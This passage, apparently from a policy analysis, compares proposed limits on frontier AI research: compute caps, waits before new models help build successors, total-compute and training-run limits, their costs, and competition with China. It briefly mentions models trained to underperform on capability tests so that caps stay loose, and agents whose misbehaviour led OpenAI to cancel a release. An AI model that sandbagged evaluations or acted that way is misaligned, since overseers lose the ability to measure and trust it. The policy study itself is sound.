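The daily cycle in demand matters much more. If customers use 10,000 chips on average, 60 percent of the peak, their pool needs almost 16,700 chips. On average, about 6,700 of these, or 40 percent, are unused. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the unused hours cost $88 million a year, nearly 40 times as much as the extra spare chips. If average demand were 82 percent of the peak, as in DeepSeek's one-day account, the unused hours would cost about $30 million a year.

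Suppose a developer with a million accelerators sets aside 51 percent of them for customers, as in Larsen and Dean's capped example. If average demand is 60 percent of the peak, about 204,000 accelerators sit idle on average, which costs $2.7 billion a year. If demand follows DeepSeek's cycle instead, the cost is still $1.2 billion, about 20 times the estimate for detailed reporting. Switching off the idle chips saves electricity, but most of the rent pays for the chips and the building.

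The developer could recover part of this loss by selling delayed processing, which OpenAI and Anthropic already offer at half price, and running those jobs at night. A less strict rule would also reduce the loss by confining only capabilities research to its own accelerators and letting customers, safety research and everything else share the rest. Capabilities research can run around the clock, so its accelerators would rarely be idle. A developer already at its research cap couldn't lawfully use accelerators left idle by customers for capabilities research anyway.

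Under the gentler rule, however, someone has to distinguish safety research from capabilities research in the shared pool, so most of the audit is still needed. Even strict separation only addresses time-slicing. A contractor with a nominal customer account would still do its research on the customers' chips, and the records would count that as customer use. An affiliate would still use its own chips.

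### Waiting before a new model may do research

Several recent proposals would limit which models may do research instead of how much computing research may use. One is from Anthropic's chief executive, who published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on November 30. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, explains that Amodei wants a legal waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. The wait could start at 60 to 90 days and become much longer.

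Anthropic has also made its own commitments. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it has delayed a training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one.

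How much a wait slows research depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers with the older model about 16 percent of the time. A 90-day wait keeps them one model behind permanently, and the nine months in the AI Futures Project's August proposal would keep them three models behind. If AI speeds up research and new models arrive every 30 days, the nine-month wait would keep them nine models behind. A fixed wait therefore has the greatest effect when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, partly because people who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically would expect the rule to slow research only slightly.

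The rule also needs to define when the wait starts, since developers often continue to train a model after they first use it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests counting from the day the developer files a hash of the model's weights with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the developer may test that version for safety and continue to train it, but may not use it internally for anything else. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. It would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, an auditor could allow early use of a named version.

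annawang deliberately lets training continue. If the developer had to stop training during each wait, it would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in its methods would pile up unused.

A waiting period spares auditors some of the hardest calculations, such as converting different chips to a common unit, estimating idle time and deciding how to average research over a quarter. But even one short session can break the rule, so samples that work well for estimating a total may miss a violation. Because testing whether a model can write training code produces such code, the exception for safety testing also has to be narrow.

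A waiting period gives a developer more reason to move research into customer accounts if the new model is already on sale. Under Patel's proposal, no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it shouldn't trust the model to develop the next one. The release date would also be public, so auditors and anyone else could check it. But a contractor could buy access on the first day and do research for the developer, and a rival could use the model too. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research, mainly to keep foreign adversaries from using them for it. If the refusals were hard to get around, they would also help against nominal accounts.

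Lifland adds that an auditor would have to check that research done on released models doesn't flow back into the company. A wait may require less classification work than a cap, but it needs an equally complete log.

### Lifland, Dean and Hubinger on caps and delays

In November 2026, people who want to slow AI development disagreed about which of these limits to try first. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he preferred blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute. He mostly had in mind a system in which outside assessors judge a model's risk before the company may use it.

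Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, replied on November 24. They compared the two policies on their own, without a risk assessment. Besides a delay of some months, they considered a freeze, which bars models above a chosen capability level from AI research. They rated caps about as good as delays and freezes, or slightly better, and said it was "very possible" that they would change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect in the long run, so they would combine the two if they could ignore politics. They considered the choice close enough that if one policy proved much easier to get adopted, supporters of either should all push for that one.

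Part of the disagreement is therefore about risk assessments. The AI Futures Project had itself argued in August that a good system of risk assessments would be better than a constant research share. A constant share gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, but extra time is most valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety work. Unlike a compute cap, risk assessments would also reward a developer for choosing a safer but less efficient design.

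Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues on the same group's blog that limits based on safety cases shouldn't come first. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the assessments would rest on debatable judgements made under commercial pressure. They might give companies a stamp of approval and change little else. Blocking a dangerous deployment also wouldn't stop someone from stealing training methods from a company with poor security.

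These objections are strongest against assessments that depend on judgement. A fixed wait doesn't require anyone to agree that a model is safe, and the auditor has to check only facts about dates and models. So the choice between a cap and a fixed wait probably depends more on how well an auditor can enforce each than on the dispute over risk assessments. Adding a wait to a cap should require little extra reporting, because Larsen and Dean's log already has a field for the model used in inference.

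### Limits on total computing and on training runs

A cap on a developer's total computing would be the easiest limit to check, because the auditor would only have to count accelerators, whether they serve customers or do research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* estimates how much such a cap might slow progress, which it measures by how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI models can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this task length. On the trend that IFP cites, task length doubles about every seven months, so the doubling time would rise to about 14 months.

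The model covers compute used for training and experiments, and assumes that better methods come from experiments that need compute, so it rules out software progress that feeds on itself without additional chips. A cap on total computing also has the predicted effect only if the split between research and customers stays the same. Suppose a developer starts with an even split and would have quadrupled its computing in a year, but a cap lets it only double. If it gives all the new chips to research, its research compute still triples, and its customers keep as much computing as they had before. The cap also gives a developer that cares most about research a reason to serve fewer customers.

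It is also a wasteful way to make a large cut. A developer that kept dividing its computing as it does now would have to give up 70 percent of its accelerators to bring capabilities research down from 66 to 20 percent of today's total. Computing for customers would fall from 19 percent of that total to less than 6 percent. Under Larsen and Dean's reallocation, research would be cut by the same amount, but customers would get 51 percent, almost nine times as much.

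Limits on training runs don't affect customers, and large runs are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The treaty would also prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40 percent of its rated speed, a group of 16 would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one.

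But such limits would leave a large developer plenty of room for research. Our example developer, with a million accelerators, could do the equivalent of a run just below 10²⁴ operations every 41 minutes, or more than 12,000 a year. It could also generate training data and run research agents without training anything. The treaty therefore restricts the research as well, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce this. Its drafters think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That small number may help less with enforcement once agents do much of the research.

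Stopping only the training runs also leaves the developer with a stock of better methods that it hasn't yet used in a large model, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Someone may steal these methods before the developer uses them. Anthropic's six-week delay could create such an overhang if its researchers continue their experiments at full speed.

| Limit | Research at other times | Nominal customer accounts | Affiliates |
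|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on research's share | Open if reports use snapshots or assignments | Open | Open |
| Separate chips | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Wait before research use | Averages don't matter, but short sessions do | Open, especially if the model is on sale | Open |
| Cap on total computing | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Limit on training runs | Closed if the rule adds up each whole run | Inference for research is allowed | Open unless the limit covers every company |

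Affiliates are a problem in every row because each limit requires defining what counts as part of the company. A cap on total computing gives a developer more reason to use affiliates, since it could move even its customer service to another company's accelerators to stay under the cap.

### Lost research and delayed benefits

Critics have a stronger argument against the cap than against the price of the audit. A cap that delays the most advanced AI by a year also delays any good that AI would do. IFP, which supports preparing for a slowdown, warns that nobody should take the decision to slow down lightly, because better AI could bring faster economic growth and cures for diseases. It prefers measures that have few downsides even if the feared risks never appear. Detailed reporting without a cap would nearly meet that standard, but a 15 percent cap would not.

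Supporters reply that the computing isn't wasted, because customers get far more of it. Leicht notes that this appeals even to some people who want rapid progress. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, doubts that AI will start improving itself at a runaway pace, and Leicht reads his view as support for using more compute for products and less for a potentially uncontrollable process. But more use of an old model can't always replace a better one. For example, a hospital that needs a drug nobody has discovered yet may gain little from more chatbot answers.

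Companies may not think the extra customers make up for the cap either. Patel argues that a leading lab expects to earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more use of today's models. If he is right, a company under a cap will have a strong incentive to look for gaps in it even while its customer business grows.

Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research might achieve some of the same purpose at a lower cost. In Gan's economic model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. An auditor would only have to verify the safety share, and moving chips between customers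 and capabilities research wouldn't break the rule. Gan's result depends heavily on how much safety researchers can achieve with the extra compute, which nobody has measured well. The rule also wouldn't provide the slowdown that some people want in order to give governments more time.

### Competition with China

American developers' lead over Chinese ones may be shorter than the delay a cap would cause. The superintelligence treaty proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Larsen and Dean expect their 15 percent cap to cause a year's delay. Amodei, who wants AI to go slower, still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

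Parrack replies that the real American advantage is in computing power, at about nine to one, and that a leading US lab has roughly 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If both labs spent 66 percent of their compute on research, the US lab could cut its share to 19 percent and still match the Chinese lab's research compute. A 20 percent cap would therefore leave the two about even, and a 15 percent cap would leave the US lab about a fifth behind. At 5 percent, as in the August example, the US lab would have about a quarter as much research compute as the Chinese lab.

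The comparison looks worse if China combines its resources, one of the objections Parrack lists. If China put half of its AI compute into one research project, even an American company with a fifth of all US compute would need to use 28 percent of its compute for research to keep up, well above either cap. American companies together would still have far more compute, but that would help only if they could pool their research too.

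Parrack also argues that developers may lose less time by slowing down than it seems. OpenAI lost weeks or months this year to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents misbehaved, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. This is plausible, but a limit on the amount of research wouldn't by itself make the remaining research more careful. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese developers would slow down too, since they learn from American models and may steal American methods.

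Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts much of the critics' premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He sees a domestic cap as a first step at best.

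### Gaming and the time needed to make a rule

Leicht's complaint that limits on inputs are easy to game applies even if every report is accurate. A cap limits accelerator-hours, but the danger comes from what models can do. Under a cap, a developer will choose its experiments better, waste fewer hours and let outsiders do whatever research the rule doesn't count.

The AI Futures Project would measure what the models can do and tighten the required shares if progress is too fast. A developer might then train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks and reviewing how the developer had trained it. Leicht would combine limits on inputs, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and direct limits on the speed of progress. Each would make up for some of the others' weaknesses,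 but the developer would have to pay for all three kinds of checks.

Leicht thinks governments will probably intervene even without a cap. If a serious incident frightens politicians before a workable rule exists, he expects them to shut down a lab or two, ban new models or order companies to use all their compute for customers. A cap with detailed reports might be less of a burden than those measures, even for the industry.

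Commenters on the AI Futures Project's August proposals raised a more practical objection. No existing statute mentions compute allocation, and one commenter estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including one or two for an agency to write it after Congress acted. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third noted that METR's access at Anthropic was voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access as soon as an audit began to limit its training. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law gives them access whether or not the bank agrees.
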